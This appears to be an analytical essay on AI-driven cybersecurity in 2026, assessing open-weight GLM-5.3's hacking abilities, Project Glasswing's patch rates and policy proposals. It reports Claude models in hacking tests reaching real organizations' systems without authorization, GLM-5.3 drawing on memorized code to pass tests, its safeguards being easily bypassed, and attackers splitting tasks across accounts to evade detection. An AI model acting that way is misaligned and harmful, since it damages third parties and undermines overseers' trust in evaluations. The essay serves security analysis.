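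OpenAI's progress did not end the defenders' head start, because OpenAI also restricted access to its strongest hacking models. GLM-5.3 was a bigger threat to that head start because anyone could download it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai announced the model in August 2026 and released its files after two weeks of safety tests with selected security partners. That was about 20 weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived".

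Graham was right that others would catch up soon, but even his shortest estimate was too long. That error was harmful because anyone who planned around six months had less time than they thought.

GLM-5.3 seems closer to Mythos Preview at building exploits than at carrying out complete attacks. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. If every scenario was run the same number of times, GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most about 23% of runs. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% on the same benchmark, though the scenarios may have differed.

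Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was partly relying on memorized code. The testers had planted flaws in open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model drew on its memory of that code. This probably makes it look better at finding flaws than it is. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what the testers changed, but this doesn't help it find a real undiscovered flaw, which is already in the version it memorized. Pogorelec notes that Irregular has seen closed models do the same.

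The gap was also short for another model, GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. GLM-5.3's lag was a little under five. Two cases are limited evidence, but both lags are shorter than Graham's minimum. GLM-5.2 also cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivaled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

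GLM-5.3 comes close to creating the situation Graham warned Congress about, in which attackers no longer need an American company's model. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic was testing a competitor, but Irregular found the same weakness when GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks. Z.ai admitted that it could not control what people did with the model after release. It argued that defenders needed an "open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Fasano and colleagues agree that the model can also help defenders.

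The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has pointed out that the predicted wave of attacks had not appeared. By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does so only a little, because a month is a short time and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai. A victim may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one.

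### Is 20 weeks enough?

Whether a head start of this length helps depends on how long it takes to find a flaw, fix it and install the patch. In an example with mostly invented numbers, the makers of the file-unpacking library get a powerful model on day 0, and attackers get an equal one on day 140. The makers take 20 days to find the missing check. Writing and testing the fix takes another 40 because the model has found many other flaws at the same time, so they publish the patch on day 60.

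Attackers can wait for their own model and find the flaw on day 140, or they can work out the flaw from the patch and build an exploit. If the second route takes five days, the median that Coates cited for mass exploitation, they can attack from day 65.

| User | Installs the patch on | Days at risk if attackers wait for the model | Days at risk if attackers study the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large web company (1 day to install) | Day 61 | 0 | 0 |
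| Typical organization (32 days) | Day 92 | 0 | 27 |
| Dental clinic (120 days) | Day 180 | 40 | 115 |

The head start completely protects the first two users from attackers who wait for the model. Only the web company is also safe from attackers who study the patch. Many patches attract no attackers, so the last column is closer to a worst case.

A better model for the library's makers would not solve this. If they found the flaw instantly, the clinic would still be open to attack for 20 days after the attackers got their model. Its 115 days of risk from the patch would not change, because they start only when the makers publish the patch. If the clinic installed the patch within five days, both risks would disappear. Coates made the same point to the House Committee on Homeland Security, saying that many organizations had long known about their vulnerabilities and had been unable to patch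 them quickly.

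## What does he say defenders, companies and governments should do now?

Graham wants defenders to use AI models now, and developers to test their models, share warnings about misuse and build defensive tools. He asks governments to help with the testing and the warnings, and to keep advanced chips out of China. Project Glasswing is the largest trial of this advice so far, and it has found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them.

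### Advice to defenders and developers

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025 that he pictured companies, government agencies and individual researchers all using models to secure the infrastructure the world relies on. In an October 2025 post on cyber defenders, Anthropic urged security teams to try the models on their own work and to build defensive tools and realistic tests, since without tests a team can't tell whether a model is helping.

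Some of Anthropic's advice has little to do with AI. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, asks software makers to release fixes faster and organizations to install them faster. It also recommends keeping detailed logs and requiring proof of identity besides a password. Anthropic admits none of this is new. The last two measures help even when no patch arrives in time, and they also help against break-ins that begin with a stolen password.

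Graham wants developers to make their models useful for defense. Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that searches a company's code for flaws, he said it was meant for security teams that need stronger defenses. Anthropic gave paying business customers access first and offered free access to maintainers of open-source software.

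He also wants developers to warn one another and the government about attacks, ideally before they happen, because better models will make new kinds of attack possible. The 2025 espionage campaign suggests another reason, since the attackers split their work among many Claude accounts so that each piece looked harmless. If attackers split their work across several companies' models, no single company would see the whole attack. Representative Andy Ogles pointed out that companies guard their proprietary information. Graham agreed that sharing was very important but did not explain how competitors would overcome this obstacle.

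In July 2026 he told Fox Business that developers should also test models for dangers before releasing them and publish what they learn. He wanted the industry and the government to agree on standards for these tests.

### Tests that reached real systems

A week after that interview, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gotten onto the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic discovered this when it reviewed its test records, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident on July 21. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

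The models were intentionally run without their cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured in the first three cases, while the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It planned an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

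These incidents complicate Graham's call for more testing. Testers have to switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it could do for a criminal, and the model is most dangerous without them. If more organizations run such tests, more of them could set up a test environment wrongly. Still, the incidents revealed faults that the models' developer needs to know about. They also make it more urgent to set the standards Graham asked for, which should cover how testers isolate and watch a model as well as what they measure.

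### What he wants from government

Graham asked Congress to put the testing role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law. CAISI was testing Claude models before release under voluntary agreements, so a developer could stop taking part. Graham argued that intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy know things companies do not about how adversaries might use a model. "It's really hard to win if we can't see the playing field," he told the House Committee on Homeland Security. He also said the tests help Anthropic release its commercial models sooner. The government can also test models whose makers have no agreement with it, as CAISI's later assessment of China's GLM-5.2 shows.

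He also asked the government to name the critical infrastructure that most needs protection, so that companies know where to direct their tools, and to open faster channels for warnings. These requests were fairly general. When Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of Homeland Security he could thank for working with Anthropic, Graham offered to follow up later. Representative Shri Thanedar raised a more specific obstacle: the law that shields companies from liability when they share such information was due to expire the following month.

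Graham's request to keep limits on chip exports to China has the weakest support. He made it shortly after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips there. He said the limits had kept Chinese models behind and so forced the attackers of 2025 to use Claude, where Anthropic could catch them.

That is a lot to infer from one campaign. Anthropic sees only the attackers who use Claude, so it can't know how many Chinese groups were already using something else. Graham also said in his prepared statement that many existing models could soon support such an attack. If so, export limits would not keep attackers dependent on Claude for long. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about eight months later, though it might have come even sooner with more chips. Anthropic also gains commercially if its Chinese competitors lack chips. Training a model takes a lot of computing power, so the limits probably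 slow Chinese developers down, but they can't guarantee that Anthropic will be able to watch the next attack.

### Who got the model first

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations also got access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. In June it added about 150 partners in more than 15 countries. Desmarais (2026), in *Anthropic expands access to Mythos despite warnings of mass cyberattacks*, reports Anthropic's warning that a successful attack on any one of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

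Starting with such organizations makes sense because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, it protects everyone who installs the update, including the dental clinic in the earlier example. But the clinic still has to install it, and Coates warned Congress that hospitals, schools and small businesses often rely on slow or manual security work. Glasswing did not help them with that work.

The program also let one company decide whose systems to protect first. Anthropic seems to have seen the problem, because at the launch it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place to run such work. It has since widened access but kept control. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that in August the company began offering business customers code scans by Mythos 5, and that they receive the results but cannot use the model directly.

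In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Everyone else gets models whose safeguards block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A small organization that hasn't been approved may therefore struggle to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face did before it turned to a Chinese model because American ones refused its requests.

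### Cheap to find, slow to fix

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. But Anthropic's May update gave no total for how many of the flaws found by partners had been fixed.

The figures for open-source software are much more complete because Anthropic publishes them on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest counts.

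| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The numbers fall steeply because people do most of the work after a model finds a candidate. Normally, one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. By November the firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them as real, although that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers may never fix. Anthropic sent other reports without this check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything.

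The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write and test a patch. In May this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The patch protects users only after they install it, and the dashboard does not measure installation.

Between the two dates in the table, Claude found about 91 new candidates a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported. This estimate is crude because many of the reports were recent, some were false alarms, and Anthropic probably misses some patches. Even so, maintainers would have to work several times faster to clear the existing reports within a year.

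Most of the money has gone toward using the model, although the slowest work falls to maintainers. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for its model and donated $4 million to the open-source organizations at launch. In March, it and six other organizations had given $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with the reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Credits can also pay for a model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to check them.

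Defenders can avoid some of the work by writing down which attacks a project is supposed to withstand before they scan it. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, does this. According to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, scans guided by such a document cost about a fifth less and spared maintainers reports about problems that the project had never promised to prevent.

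### Was Glasswing "a major success"?

Graham told Fox Business on July 23 that he thought Glasswing had been "a major success". He praised the cooperation with the US government and said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had thought carefully about which flaws to fix first and how to distribute the fixes.

The security expert Bruce Schneier had been much less impressed by the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the program "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The complaint about patching is still largely right for open-source software, but the one about trust is weaker now that Anthropic has published details of about a hundred flaws.

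Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, made a more detailed case in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count of 629 patches is probably the better measure, because the ledger does not identify a flaw until its disclosure period ends and so may well lag. But even 629 is a small share of the flaws Claude found.

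Garrity also noticed that the ledger's duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600 since September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they don't support his view that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. They are evidence of poor sorting, and they probably wasted maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already reported many of them.

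Garrity also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. He took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that the program worked, since its purpose was to fix flaws before attackers used them.

Graham's verdict seems fair for partners like Mozilla, which have staff to fix their own code, but it is too generous for open-source software. Glasswing was supposed to give defenders time to patch. More than two months after GLM-5.3 became available to everyone in August, about 88% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch. Anthropic itself wrote in October that Glasswing had not reduced risk enough. No one has measured how many attacks the program prevented, which would be the best test of its success.

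### Scanning, proofs and the Cyber Mission

Anthropic launched its OSS Scanner on October 8 to get around the shortage of human reviewers. It scans important open-source projects for free and sends the reports straight to maintainers who sign up. Anthropic lists the scanner among the projects of the Frontier Red Team, which Graham leads.

The scanner saves Anthropic's reviewers time by leaving the checking to maintainers. Results have varied widely. The maintainer of radare2 found no false alarms in 372 reports. Daniel Stenberg of curl rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That restriction is sensible, but it excludes the most overwhelmed maintainers.

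Another project could eventually make some of this searching unnecessary. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. A proof can show that a certain kind of flaw is absent, which a scan cannot do. For the file-unpacking library in the earlier example, a proof might show that no file below a certain size can make the program write outside its reserved memory.

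A computer can check each step of such a proof, which saves scarce human attention. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. The new proofs cover much less. Some apply only to small test programs built from a library and to inputs up to a set size, and they rule out only specified errors. Still, these proofs come closer than scanning to the "permanent advantage" that Graham asked for.

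The scanner is also part of the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a long-term program announced the same day. The other part is for critical infrastructure, starting with power grids, water systems and transportation networks. The company will provide models, threat research and on-site engineers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that Anthropic will combine these with the expertise of established cybersecurity companies.

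Engineers on site are a promising addition because they can help with installation, which Glasswing mostly left to others. But *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the warning that such infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". For example, a water company may depend on equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates, or that the company can't shut down to install an update.
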